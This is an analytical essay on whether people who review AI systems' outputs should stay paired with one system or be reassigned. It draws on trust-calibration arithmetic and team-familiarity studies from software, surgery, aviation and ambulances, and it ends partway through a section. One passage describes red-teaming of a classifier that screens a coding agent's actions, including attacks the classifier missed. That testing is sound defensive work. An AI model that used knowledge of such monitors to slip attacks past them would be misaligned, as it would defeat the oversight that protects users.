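# Stable Pairing and Reassignment of Reviewers in the Oversight of AI Systems

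## Reviewing an AI system, and who is assigned to do it

Human oversight of an AI system means people watch what the system does and step in when its outputs or actions could cause harm. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Other organisations set it up voluntarily to catch failures that the system's developers did not foresee. "Reviewer" here means a person who checks an AI system's outputs or actions and can accept, correct or stop them.

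Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that oversight "does not arise incidentally" and that an organisation must designate people, train them and give them a place in its structure. Their framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, draws on computing, psychology, philosophy and law. The AI Act similarly requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it (European Commission, *Article 26*, paragraph 2).

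That paragraph does not say how long the same person should stay with the same system. Stable pairing keeps the same reviewer, or the same small group, with the same AI system over many tasks. Reassignment changes which reviewer works with which system, on a schedule, at random or as needed. A reviewer who has watched a system for months may know where it tends to go wrong, while a newcomer may look more closely and has no past approvals to defend. The choice depends on whether working with a system repeatedly makes a reviewer's trust more accurate, and whether oversight improves as a result.

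### Three kinds of review

Some reviewers approve an AI system's actions one at a time. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a developer's instructions. By default, it originally asked the user for approval before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The developer who set the task was therefore also the reviewer. Gaube and colleagues allow for this, since they treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can fill at the same time.

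In August 2026 Anthropic changed that default for its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A classifier, a second automated system that separates acceptable actions from risky ones, now checks each action. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Anthropic treats the agent as stuck and manual approval returns. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. A developer who works this way sees few of the agent's actions, and those few are not typical, so approving them is a poor way to learn the agent's habits.

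Checking a finished output is slower work. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a particular patient. The radiologist can compare the whole report with the scan and change it before anyone acts on it. Software teams similarly check pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. According to *Review output from Copilot*, by the code-hosting company GitHub, if a repository requires approvals, the person who asked the Copilot agent for the code cannot supply one that counts, so another reviewer must approve. That reviewer need not always be a person. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), a repository can now allow Copilot's automated review to submit an approval that counts toward the required number.

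The remaining kind of review is an assessment for a developer, usually by specialists and often before or around a release. While preparing the change to Claude Code, Anthropic worked for two weeks with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, then gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that the classifier had missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Anthropic also hired another company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each against several models. Apollo began its second round knowing how the earlier version had failed, which is stable pairing on a small scale. Longer arrangements, such as outside evaluators working inside AI companies, raise more serious questions about independence.

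### What can stay fixed

Keeping the same reviewer with the same system involves several conditions, and an organisation may hold one steady while another changes. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist might check the reports that an AI system drafts from head scans. If the hospital gives the job to a colleague, the person changes. If the supplier updates the model, the AI version changes, even though the duty roster stays the same. If the hospital starts to use the system on chest scans as well, the kind of work changes. If it adds a second reader or replaces the senior radiologist who audits the reports, the review group changes while the original pairing continues.

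Researchers who study teams call two of these changes turnover and task change. Turnover is the replacement of a team member, human or AI. An update that alters how an AI system behaves counts as turnover even if the product keeps its name. In a task change, the kind of work changes but the members stay the same.

Official advice can be hard to interpret unless one keeps these parts separate. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests that institutions rotate operators "across tasks to avoid habituation". An institution could do that by moving people between systems or by giving them different work on the same system, but only the former is reassignment. Another item concerns the AI version. It has institutions re-evaluate their oversight whenever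 they update a system, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. A third item concerns the review group and covers having more than one person independently check decisions with serious effects.

A pairing scheme cannot make up for bad review conditions. The EDPS (2025) warned that assigning a person to verify outputs is not enough by itself, and adopted four conditions for effective oversight: a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. Long experience with a system might help a reviewer know what information to look for, but it might also harm the reviewer's intentions if they develop a stake in the system's success. It does not give reviewers the authority to override when their manager forbids it.

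### Trust, reliance and the catch rate

Most research on people and automation takes its vocabulary from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on trust in several disciplines. Lee and See define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent may be a person or a machine. Beliefs about the agent shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit.

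Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an AI system's output, and it can differ from trust. One radiologist may trust a system but still check every line because hospital policy requires it, while another may distrust it but sign the report because forty more are waiting. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones.

Calibrated trust here means trust that matches how reliable the system is, both overall and on each kind of case. Lee and See define "calibration" more narrowly, as the match between trust and the system's capability. They use "resolution" for how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and "specificity" for how far trust attaches to particular functions of the system and follows changes in its capability over time. Reviewers need all three because they judge individual outputs rather than the system in general.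 A reviewer with calibrated trust knows roughly where the error boundary is, the line between the cases the system gets right and those it gets wrong.

An example shows why the wider sense matters. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 40 outputs, and 30 of those are wrong. The catch rate, the share of the system's errors that review detects, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The reviewer has also rejected 10 of the 950 correct outputs.

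Now suppose a different reviewer knows only that the system is right 95% of the time, and rejects 50 outputs at random. This reviewer accepts 95% of outputs, exactly matching the system's accuracy, but on average the 50 rejections contain only 2.5 of the errors.

| | Selective reviewer | Random reviewer (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted | 960 (96%) | 950 (95%) |
| Errors caught, of 50 | 30 | 2.5 |
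| Catch rate | 60% | 5% |
| Right outputs lost, of 950 | 10 | 47.5 |
| Errors among accepted outputs | 2.1% | 5% |
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 970 | 905 |

The outputs that the random reviewer accepts are as likely to be wrong as they were before the review. Accepting everything unread would have produced 950 correct decisions, 45 more than the random reviewer made. Yet a manager who saw only the acceptance rates would think the random reviewer slightly better matched to the system, because a reviewer's trust can be right on average without helping to separate correct outputs from wrong ones.

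Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give the distinction a formal basis. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI system's recommendation when it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr[a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H]

The final decision is a, the system's recommendation is y^AI, and the person's own judgement is y^H. The shortfall from the best attainable performance has two parts: reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

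The same division can be applied to the 1,000 outputs if we assume, for simplicity, that a perfect reviewer could recognise every error and so make 1,000 correct decisions. If that reviewer rejected only 40 outputs, they would make 990 correct decisions. The selective reviewer makes 970, losing 10 by rejecting too few outputs and 20 by rejecting some of the wrong ones. The random reviewer rejects the right number, so they have no reliance loss, but they lose 95 to poor discrimination.

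This count weights a missed error and a needless rejection equally, though they are seldom equally bad. Changing the weights does not make random rejection the best choice. It beats accepting everything only when a missed error is more than 19 times as bad as a needless rejection, and in that case rejecting everything is better still.

Signal detection theory, which comes from psychology, separates the same two things, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to decisions made with AI support. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell signal from noise, and in review the signal is an error. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence a person requires before deciding. Sensitivity is calculated as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the catch rate, F is the share of right outputs rejected, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The selective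 reviewer has a d′ of about 2.6, and the random reviewer has a d′ of zero. A reviewer who only becomes more trusting requires more evidence before rejecting an output, which changes c but not d′. Stable pairing must therefore raise d′ to do what its supporters hope.

An acceptance rate is not enough to determine either quantity. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that how often a person agrees with an AI system does not show whether they agreed when it was right. A person may also agree with a correct output because they reached the same answer independently. For that reason, many researchers record a person's own decision before showing them the system's advice. An organisation that wants to measure a catch rate likewise needs an independent way to find out which outputs were wrong.

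Calibration also has a limit. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites an argument that it makes no difference when the person's performance and the automation's are highly correlated. If a radiologist and an AI system miss the same faint bleeds, knowing how often the system misses them will not help the radiologist see one.

### The argument for stable pairing

The case for keeping reviewers where they are rests on four premises:

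1. People who work together repeatedly work better together.
2. This also holds when one partner is an AI system, which stays the same long enough for a person to come to know it.
3. What the reviewer gains is more accurate trust, and not only more trust.
4. Lost attention and lost independence do not cancel the gain.

If all four hold, an organisation should by default keep a reviewer with the same system over many tasks, because the reviewer will catch more of the system's errors without rejecting more of its good work.

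The first premise is about team familiarity, or how much a team's members have worked together before. The premise would be false if reshuffled teams did as well as familiar ones once their members had equal skill and practice at the task. Practice is hard to separate from familiarity, because people who have worked together for a year have usually also done the work for a year. An improvement that comes from practice would carry over to a new partner.

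The second premise makes two claims, and either could be false. Human partners adjust to each other, explain themselves and remember past mistakes. The benefit of familiarity may depend on these behaviors, and an AI system may show them only partly or not at all. The premise would also fail if suppliers' updates moved the error boundary faster than a reviewer could learn it. It would be weakened, but not overturned, if a newcomer could learn as much from a page of notes on the system's known faults as from months of working with it. The reviewer's knowledge would still be real, but there would be little reason to keep the same person in place.

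On the third premise, months of review supply plenty of evidence about a system, but the evidence may be bad. Lee and See distinguish trust based on performance (what the automation does) from trust based on process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A reviewer who checks outputs mostly collects evidence of performance. That evidence is distorted if the reviewer gets no outcome feedback, meaning later reports of whether accepted or rejected outputs were right, because errors the reviewer misses then look like successes. The premise would be refuted if experienced reviewers accepted more outputs than new ones did but were no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

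The fourth premise can fail even if the other three are true. To catch an error a reviewer has to look at the output properly, recognise the error, and then act on it, so the catch rate is the product of three probabilities:

catch rate = P(looks) × P(recognises, having looked) × P(acts, having recognised)

Familiarity should raise the share of errors a reviewer recognises. Complacency, which is checking less than the risk warrants because past work has gone well, lowers the share of outputs the reviewer checks properly. A loss of independence, which is freedom from ties or incentives that would make a reviewer reluctant to report a fault, lowers the share of recognised errors that the reviewer reports. To use invented figures, a new reviewer who checks 90% of outputs properly, recognises half of the errors in them and reports every one has a catch rate of 45%. A long-standing reviewer who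 knows the system better might recognise 70% of the errors, but if that reviewer checks only 60% of outputs properly and reports 95% of the errors recognised, the catch rate is about 40%. If long-paired reviewers had a lower catch rate than reassigned ones, and did not make up for it by wrongly rejecting fewer correct outputs, that would refute the premise.

If any of the first three premises is false, the argument gives no reason to prefer stable pairing or to avoid it, and an organisation could decide on cost or convenience. If the fourth is false, there is a reason to reassign reviewers. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to stable or changing pairings with an AI system and counted the errors they caught, so each premise has to be tested on evidence from other settings, beginning with all-human teams.

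## What working together repeatedly does for human teams

Most research on team familiarity comes from software firms, hospitals and airlines, where employers keep records of who worked with whom. If familiar teams do better there than equally skilled teams of strangers, the first premise holds for people. What they do better also matters for oversight, because a team can become faster without becoming better at catching mistakes.

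### Why familiar teams might do better

Staats (2012), in *Unpacking Team Familiarity*, brings together several explanations, including that people who work together learn who knows what. Psychologists call this shared knowledge a transactive memory system. In an operating theatre, for example, a nurse may know which of two anaesthetists has dealt with a rare drug reaction before, and ask that one first. A team of strangers may have the same knowledge but take longer to find it. Staats adds that a manager who has worked with people before can give each person work that suits them.

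Familiar teams may also need fewer words to coordinate, because they develop a common vocabulary and learn each other's pace. *Shared Team Experiences and Team Effectiveness* (Luciano, Bartels and colleagues, 2018) draws on social entrainment, the theory that people adjust their behaviour to one another's rhythm and to the rhythm of the task. A nurse who has assisted the same surgeon fifty times can have the next instrument ready before the surgeon asks.

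Finally, people may be more willing to speak up in front of colleagues they know. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can ask a question or admit a mistake without suffering for it. Staats cites research suggesting that members of teams with this belief share their mistakes more readily. He also expects people who have built trust to ask the best-qualified colleague for help, not just the most approachable one.

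Some of these explanations suggest more benefit for oversight than others. Readiness to speak up should directly raise the share of recognised errors that people act on. Knowing who knows what could help people recognise errors, if it includes knowing where a colleague tends to make mistakes. Needing fewer words saves time, but its value for oversight is less clear, because when one pilot stops announcing actions in advance, the other has less chance to object.

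### Measuring familiarity

Researchers usually count how many earlier projects each pair of team members shared, then take the average over all pairs. For a team of n people, where p_ij is the number of earlier projects that members i and j shared, familiarity is:

F = (sum of p_ij over all pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose a surgeon has done 12 earlier operations with an anaesthetist and 3 with a nurse, while the anaesthetist and the nurse have never worked together. The average number of shared operations per pair is (12 + 3 + 0)/3 = 5, the same as for a team in which every pair has shared five.

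The two teams may not perform equally well. In *Team Familiarity and Productivity in Cardiac Surgery Operations*, Avgerinos and Gokpinar (2017) studied 6,206 heart operations at a private European hospital over seven years. They found that teams were less productive when familiarity varied widely from pair to pair, and that a single "bottleneck-pair" could hold back the whole team, apparently because knowledge did not pass freely between the two. In the example, that pair would most likely be the anaesthetist and the nurse.

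The average also leaves out the conditions in which people worked together. Using data on software projects, Staats found that earlier joint work at the same site improved later performance significantly more than joint work between sites. He also found that a manager's familiarity with the engineers had a different effect from the engineers' familiarity with each other. And the average ignores partner exposure, the number of different partners a person has worked with before.

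One reviewer and one AI system form only one pair, so the measure becomes a count of the tasks they have shared. That count does not show whether the reviewer learned anything from those tasks.

### Software projects and surgical operations

The largest effects in this literature come from Wipro, an Indian software services company. *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (Huckman and Staats, 2013) describes a study the two carried out there with David Upton. They used personnel records to determine who had worked together over the previous three years, across 1,004 projects and 11,376 employees. When team members' familiarity with each other was 50% higher, teams produced 19% fewer defects and strayed 30% less from their budgets.

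A 50% increase in familiarity can be small in absolute terms, such as from an average of two shared projects per pair to three, or from 0.2 to 0.3. Huckman and Staats therefore tell managers that a little familiarity helps a lot, and that a team can benefit without keeping all the same members.

Huckman and Staats also report that familiarity predicted performance in the Wipro study better than the individual experience of team members or their managers did. This suggests that the benefit of familiarity doesn't come only from practice, since we would then expect individual experience to be the better predictor.

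Selection is harder to rule out. Managers may keep a team together because it did well on its last project, in which case good performance leads to familiarity as well as the reverse. People who get on badly may also ask to move, leaving the more compatible members together. Wipro did not assign teams at random, so the 19% is probably best read as an association that partly reflects selection.

Huckman and Staats open with the example of an orthopaedic surgeon who replaces a knee in 20 minutes, when most surgeons take one to two hours. He works with two dedicated teams, including nurses who have been with him for 18 years, and he says that few of his methods would be practical without them. But he also replaces more than 550 knees a year, uses only one brand of artificial knee, and prefers epidurals to general anaesthesia. Any of these might make him faster even with a team of strangers,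 so it is hard to tell how much of his speed comes from working with the same people.

They describe two further studies with results in the same direction. In another study at Wipro, teams whose members had diverse experience generally performed worse, but highly familiar teams benefited from that diversity. In a study of audit and consulting teams, clients rated the performance of highly familiar teams 10% better. A client's rating is weak evidence of whether an audit team found everything it should have, because clients do not always welcome what auditors find.

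In surgery the evidence is more mixed. Luciano and colleagues call the evidence on shared team experience "equivocal" and cite studies that found positive effects, negative effects, and performance that rises and then falls as shared experience grows. They suspected that the effect depends on the task, and tested this on 8,236 operations from one year at a large hospital in the south-western United States. They measured how often the members of a team had worked together on the same type of operation, and their main outcome was the team's efficiency.

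For operations the hospital rarely performed, efficiency rose steadily with shared experience. For common operations, it rose at first, then levelled off and fell. Both patterns were stronger for harder operations. Avgerinos and Gokpinar also found that familiarity helped more in complex operations, and that familiarity gained on complex operations helped more than familiarity gained on simple ones.

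Luciano and colleagues attribute the downturn to complacency. They argue that team members watch less closely once they have a comfortable routine for an operation that the hospital performs several times a day. They interviewed 30 operating-room staff to develop the theory, but they could not measure attention during operations from the hospital's archive. Fatigue, boredom, or the way managers staff routine cases could also explain the downturn. Because their measure combines experience with the team and experience with the task, it cannot separate the effect of familiarity with teammates from that of practice at the task.

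If the pattern is general, it matters for AI review, because most review, like the common operation, is done often. A radiologist who checks forty AI-drafted head scan reports a day is repeatedly doing the same task with the same partner. Luciano and colleagues found that under these conditions, more shared experience eventually stopped helping.

### Accidents on a crew's first day

Huckman and Staats also write that 73% of commercial aviation incidents happen on a crew's first day of flying together. The percentage matches a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. For *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the NTSB examined all 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 that it had investigated in depth and in which it had named the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor.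 It knew whether the captain and first officer were on their first day together in only 15 of these accidents, and in 11 of those 15 (73%) they were.

The percentage does not by itself show that new crews are more dangerous, because it has to be compared with the share of all flights they fly. If first-day crews flew 73% of all flights, they would have about 73% of the accidents even if familiarity made no difference. Airlines form new crews all the time, so that share is not negligible.

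The NTSB estimated the share of crews' flying days that are a captain and first officer's first day together. It asked four airlines how long, on average, these pairs stayed together in a randomly chosen month of 1993. If a pairing lasts n days on average, about 1/n of flying days are first days, so an average of 3.3 days gives about 30%. The same method works for first flights.

Suppose all 15 accidents happened at airlines like the small passenger airline in the NTSB's sample, where first days made up 30.3% of the total. Out of 1,000 days of flying, 303 would be first days and 697 would be later ones. The 11 accidents on first days would be a rate of 3.6 per hundred days, and the 4 on later days would be a rate of 0.57 per hundred. First days would then be 6.3 times as risky. The 1,000-day total is invented, so the two rates are not real accident rates, but their ratio would be the same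 for any total.

The next table repeats the calculation for each airline, using the 11 of 15 accidents on a first day and the 7 of 16 on a first flight.

| Airline | First flights, share of all flights | Risk relative to later flights | First days, share of all days | Risk relative to later days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major airline 1 | 2.8% | 27 times | 6.8% | 38 times |
| Major airline 2 | 3.9% | 19 times | not available | |
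| Small passenger airline | 10.5% | 6.6 times | 30.3% | 6.3 times |
| Small cargo airline | 7.1% | 10 times | not available | |

The ratio ranges from about 6 to 38 depending on which airline supplies the base rate, so no single figure represents it well, but it is well above 1 for every airline. If familiarity had no effect, the chance that 11 or more of 15 accidents would happen on the first day would be less than one in a thousand, even at the highest base rate, 30.3%.

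Missing data are a bigger worry than chance, because investigators may have been more likely to note a crew's history when the two pilots had only just met. In the extreme case where all 22 accidents without data involved crews past their first day together, the first-day share would be 11 out of 37, or 30%, which is what the small passenger airline's schedule would produce if familiarity had no effect. On the same assumption, the share on a crew's first flight would be 7 out of 37, or 19%, which is still above the base rate at all four airlines.

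Another problem is that the base rates come from 1993, after the last accident in the sample, and from airlines that may not resemble the ones that had the accidents. The 1/n method is also strictly valid only if new pairings are spread randomly over time, which the NTSB called a reasonable working assumption for the industry.

Inexperience may also explain some of the apparent effect of unfamiliarity, if new first officers change captains more often than others do. More than half of the first officers in the accidents were in their first year in that job. The NTSB could not say how unusual this was, because experience varied so much among the airlines that gave it comparison data. Captains were at the controls in most of the accidents, which could be because captains often choose to fly the aircraft themselves on their first flight with a new first officer. The NTSB checked this and found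 that 7 of the 12 accidents with a captain at the controls and the relevant data did not happen on the pair's first flight together.

A useful further check would be the other 38 major accidents of the period, in which the NTSB did not name the crew's actions as a factor. If first-day crews were as common in those accidents, the airlines' schedules would explain the pattern. If they were much rarer, the case for an effect of familiarity would be much stronger. In *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the US aviation regulator about the study, the NTSB itself claimed only to have found "a number of potentially interesting associations" despite the limits of accident data. That seems about right. The study makes it likely that crews who have just met have more accidents, but it leaves the size of the difference very uncertain.

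### Crews in flight simulators

Simulators avoid the base-rate problem because every crew flies the same scenario. The NASA study that started much of this discussion was about fatigue. In *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3*, Foushee, Lauber and colleagues (1986) put 20 volunteer airline crews through a realistic flight with a mechanical fault and a high workload. Half flew it within two or three hours of finishing three days of intensive short-haul duty, and the other half flew it after at least three days off.

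The crews coming off duty were more tired, but an expert observer generally rated their performance as significantly better. The researchers, quoted on the blog Isegoria, explained that most of the tired crews had just spent three days flying as a team, while the rested pilots normally had not flown together recently. When the researchers reanalysed the data, whether the two pilots had recently flown together mattered far more than whether they were tired. According to the NTSB's account of the study, the familiar crews also made fewer serious errors.

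This is better evidence than the accident records, but it does not isolate the effect of familiarity. Pilots who had just flown with the same partner for three days also had recent practice with the aircraft and its procedures, which could account for part of the difference. With only 20 crews, it is difficult to separate the two effects. Giving some of the tired pilots a new partner for the simulator session would have separated them.

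The crews coming off duty communicated significantly more than the rested crews, which is evidence against the idea that familiar teams talk less. Three days together may have made it easier for them to talk. That is a better fit with the explanation that familiar teammates speak up more than with the explanation that they coordinate without words.

Ten years later, a US Air Force comparison found the opposite. In some units, the Air Force put crews together for a short time and then split them up, as airlines do, and called these crews "formed". In others, it kept "fixed" crews together indefinitely. Barker, Clothier and colleagues (1996), in *Crew resource management*, had nine fixed and eight formed crews fly the same mission in a simulator for the KC-135, a plane that refuels other aircraft in flight. The mission included an emergency, and trained observers recorded errors and teamwork.

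The fixed crews made more minor errors, 4.4 per mission against 2.6. The researchers found no difference in major errors or in how well the crews worked as a team. They suggested a "familiarity decline", in which performance falls when crew members become too used to each other.

With only 17 crews, the estimate of the difference is imprecise. The published test statistic (t = 2.32, p = 0.036) implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 3.5 extra minor errors per mission, so the true difference could be almost zero or about twice what the study found. Minor errors may also matter little. If a crew skips a routine call because both pilots know what comes next, the observer records an error, but it may not endanger the aircraft. But finding no difference in major errors among so few crews is weak evidence that none exists.

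The two simulator studies do not necessarily conflict, because they compare different amounts of familiarity. NASA's familiar crews had mostly flown together for a few days, and the unfamiliar ones hardly at all. The Air Force compared crews kept together for a short time with crews kept together indefinitely. Both results would follow if performance improves quickly over the first few days and declines slowly after a long time. Luciano and colleagues found that pattern for common operations. Staats mentions a 1982 study by Ralph Katz in which the decline took more than five years to appear, and suggests that teams that last only months are less likely to decline.

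The exact shape of this curve is uncertain because the studies cover different jobs and measure different outcomes. It also seems to depend on the task. Luciano and colleagues found that efficiency on rarely performed operations kept rising with shared experience. A manager therefore cannot assume that a longer pairing is always better, especially for work that a team does every day.

### Catching a partner's mistakes

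Speed, budgets and clients' ratings say little about whether people catch each other's mistakes. Wipro's defect counts come closer, but they mix two things. The defects in finished software are the ones that someone made and nobody caught:

errors that remain = errors made × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a team makes 100 errors and catches 60 of them, which leaves 40. Reducing the remaining errors by 19% would leave about 32. The team could get there by making only 81 errors and still catching 60% of them, or by making 100 errors and catching 68%. Only the second would be an improvement in review, since better coordination would produce the first by helping people who understand each other make fewer mistakes where their work meets.

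Someone who reviews an AI system's finished output can only catch errors the system has already made. A developer who also writes a coding agent's instructions is in a better position, because experience with the agent may help the developer write instructions that lead to fewer errors.

Airline cockpits offer more direct evidence, because catching mistakes is part of the job. While one pilot flies, the other has to watch for errors and challenge them before they threaten the flight. The NTSB found 70 failures to do so in 31 of the 37 accidents it reviewed. In 53 of the 70, the NTSB had identified the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident.

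The NTSB could not tell whether the monitoring pilot had missed the error or had noticed it and kept quiet because, as its letter explains, a lapse of attention or reasoning rarely leaves a trace in the wreckage. It therefore could not separate two failures that lower the catch rate, failing to look for or recognise an error and failing to act on it.

Poor tactical decisions, such as continuing an unstable approach instead of breaking off the landing, made up 22% of the errors that pilots could have challenged but 40% of those that went unchallenged. The NTSB suggested that a first officer may worry that questioning a decision will look like questioning the captain's authority. Many of these errors were also failures to act, so there was no clear moment to speak up.

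A first officer who knows the captain may find it easier to object, or may assume that the captain will correct the problem as usual. The NTSB's counts combine new and familiar crews, so they do not show which response is more common.

Flight crews have much room for improvement, even on ordinary flights. *The NOTECHS+*, a paper on assessing the non-technical skills of aviation and emergency staff, summarises a study in which observers watched 323 flights at a South-East Asian airline and recorded 508 errors. The crews failed to notice almost half of the errors and dealt effectively with fewer than a quarter.

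Thomas and Petrilli (2006), in *Crew Familiarity*, compared flight crews who had recently flown together with crews who had not. Observers watched 154 normal flights at a commercial airline, 31% of them with unfamiliar crews. The unfamiliar crews made errors at a higher rate and made different types of error, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they managed errors after making them.

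Of the research on human teams, this study comes closest to measuring a catch rate, and it separates the number of mistakes crews made from the share they caught. Familiar crews made fewer mistakes but showed no sign of catching a larger share of them. With only about 48 flights in the unfamiliar group, the study could have missed a modest difference. It was also not an experiment, and airlines may schedule familiar and unfamiliar crews on different kinds of flight.

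The first premise therefore has reasonable support as a claim about the quality and efficiency of joint work, particularly early in a partnership and on rare or difficult tasks. It has much less support as a claim about review. In Thomas and Petrilli's data, good error management correlated strongly with the crew's non-technical performance, which covers skills such as communication and decision-making. Familiarity had no significant effect on those skills, and an airline can train pilots in them whether or not it keeps the same two people together.

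## What changing partners and tasks costs, and what it teaches

A nurse who always assists the same surgeon gets to know that surgeon well but never sees how other surgeons work. Studies that measure only familiarity do not measure this loss. Weighing it against the benefits of staying together is easier if we separate three changes that managers often make in a single decision.

A team experiences turnover when, for example, one of two developers who review a coding agent's work leaves and a colleague takes over. Task change would be both developers and the agent moving from the company's website to its payment system. Partner exposure describes a person's history, whereas turnover and task change happen to a team. A developer who has reviewed code from five different agents has more partner exposure than one who has worked with only one.

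When a manager moves a reviewer to another system, the turnover is immediate, but the benefit of wider exposure comes later and possibly on a different system. A study that follows a team for a few weeks after a swap will therefore mostly record the disadvantages.

Bedwell (2019) notes in *Adaptive Team Performance* that research on turnover has concentrated on newcomers, although organisations often leave a departing member's place empty or fill it with an experienced employee they already have. A reassigned reviewer is usually a replacement of this last kind.

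### When the work changes and the team does not

In *Fluid Tasks and Fluid Teams*, Huckman and Staats (2011) tested whether familiar colleagues cope best when a customer changes its mind halfway through a project. They studied up to 562 software projects that Wipro completed between 2004 and 2006, and measured task change as the share of a project's requirements that changed during the work. This share averaged 19%.

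They also looked at varied experience, which a team can have in two ways. Each member may have worked for many customers, or each may have worked for a different one. For the former, Huckman and Staats scored each person as:

1 − (sum of p_j² over all customers)

Here p_j is the share of the person's earlier projects that were for customer j. Someone who has served only one customer scores 0, and someone who has divided their projects equally among four scores 0.75. The team's score is the average of its members' scores. A separate measure captured how much the members' histories differed. A team of four specialists who had each served only one customer, different for each person, would score 0 on the first measure and high on the second.

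The next table uses their estimates to show how effort changes when task change rises by one standard deviation, from 19% of requirements to 46%. Effort is the working time a project uses relative to the agreed estimate. Each team below the first row is one standard deviation above average on the named measure and average on the others.

| Team | Change in effort, in percentage points of the estimate |
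|---|---|
| Average on every measure | +2.6 |
| Each member has more varied experience | −1.9 |
| Members differ more from one another | +5.5 |
| Members are more familiar with one another | +1.5 |

The difference between the familiar team and the average one is well within the margin of error. Huckman and Staats tested five outcomes, including defects, and familiarity did not reliably help a team cope with task change on any of them. Varied experience within individual members helped on all five, while differences between members hurt on most.

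Familiarity did help teams whose members had dissimilar backgrounds keep closer to their effort and schedule estimates, but it did not reduce their defects.

Huckman and Staats suggest that habit may explain why familiarity did not help with task change. If new requirements mean an engineer now depends on a different colleague, the habit of asking the previous one gets in the way. Their data included how many requirements changed, but not whether the changes affected who depended on whom.

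A laboratory experiment gave a more favourable result. In *Varied Experience, Team Familiarity, and Learning* (2009), Staats, Gino and Pisano had 24 teams of three students play computer games repeatedly. When the work was varied, familiar teams learned faster than unfamiliar ones, which the researchers attributed to psychological safety. I would give this result little weight on its own, because it comes from a working paper and journals have since retracted other papers by Gino over concerns about their data. It also may not conflict with the Wipro finding, since the students had several tasks that stayed the same over time, whereas Wipro's customers changed the requirements during the project.

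A radiologist whose AI system moves from head scans to chest scans is in much the same position as the Wipro teams. If the findings from those teams carry over, experience with many kinds of scan may help that radiologist more than long experience with the system.

The Wipro paper also makes it less likely that the company's earlier familiarity results arose because managers kept successful teams together. Huckman and Staats found no sign that colleagues were less likely to work together again after a project that went badly. Project managers did not pick their own teams. They could reject people the human resources group proposed, but said they seldom did.

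### New recruits on London ambulances

The London Ambulance Service usually gives its senior paramedics a regular partner. New recruits spend their first two years on a relief roster, filling in for absent colleagues, so some recruits work mostly with one person and others with dozens. In *Learning from Many*, Akşin, Deo and colleagues (2020) used this variation to measure the effects of familiarity and partner exposure together.

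The study used records of 5,773 ambulance trips in 2011, involving 81 recruits and 702 senior paramedics. One recruit made 180 trips with 14 partners, with 76% of the trips alongside the same person. Another made 162 trips with 34 partners, and no more than 20% of them with any one partner.

Schedulers assigned recruits wherever there was a gap, subject to rules on rest and notice, and the roster manager could not see how well recruits had performed. Selection is therefore less of a worry than at Wipro, although filling gaps is not quite random assignment.

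To measure partner exposure, Akşin and colleagues used the same sum of squared shares that appears in the Wipro formula, applied to partners instead of customers:

concentration = sum over all partners of (trips with that partner ÷ all trips)²

A recruit who has made 50 trips with each of two partners scores 0.5 for concentration, while one who has made 99 trips with one partner and a single trip with another scores 0.98. Low concentration means high exposure. A simple count of partners predicted performance less well, so both the number of partners and how evenly a recruit's experience was spread among them seem to matter.

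The researchers timed two parts of each trip. Picking up a patient took about 30 minutes on average. The crew had to find and stabilise the patient, make a rough diagnosis and get the patient into the ambulance, which could mean calming a distraught relative or moving someone out of a cramped motel room. Clinical guidelines left room for judgement, and the crew had no guidelines for the non-clinical work. Handing the patient over at the hospital took about 16 minutes and was more standardised. The crew gave a nurse the main facts from a report form, then moved the patient to a bed.

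Crews whose recruit had worked with only one partner took 5.3 minutes longer at the scene than crews whose recruit had the widest possible exposure to different partners. Few recruits were near either extreme. A more realistic difference in exposure, one standard deviation, corresponded to just over a minute.

Familiarity saved time too. Each earlier trip a crew had made together cut 0.84 seconds from the time at the scene, which adds up to 3.5 minutes for the most familiar pair in the data, with 248 trips together. The researchers detected no effect of a recruit's total number of trips, or of experience with the patient's particular condition, after accounting for partners. So the benefit of familiarity here was probably not just practice.

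Exposure to different partners made no clear difference at handover until a recruit had made about 157 trips, the median for recruits' first four months. After that, the widest possible exposure saved 3.8 minutes compared with having had a single partner. The saving was concentrated in busy periods. The researchers found some evidence that exposure also helped more at the scene when crews were busy, but that result depended on how they adjusted for workload.

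### Why many partners might teach more than one

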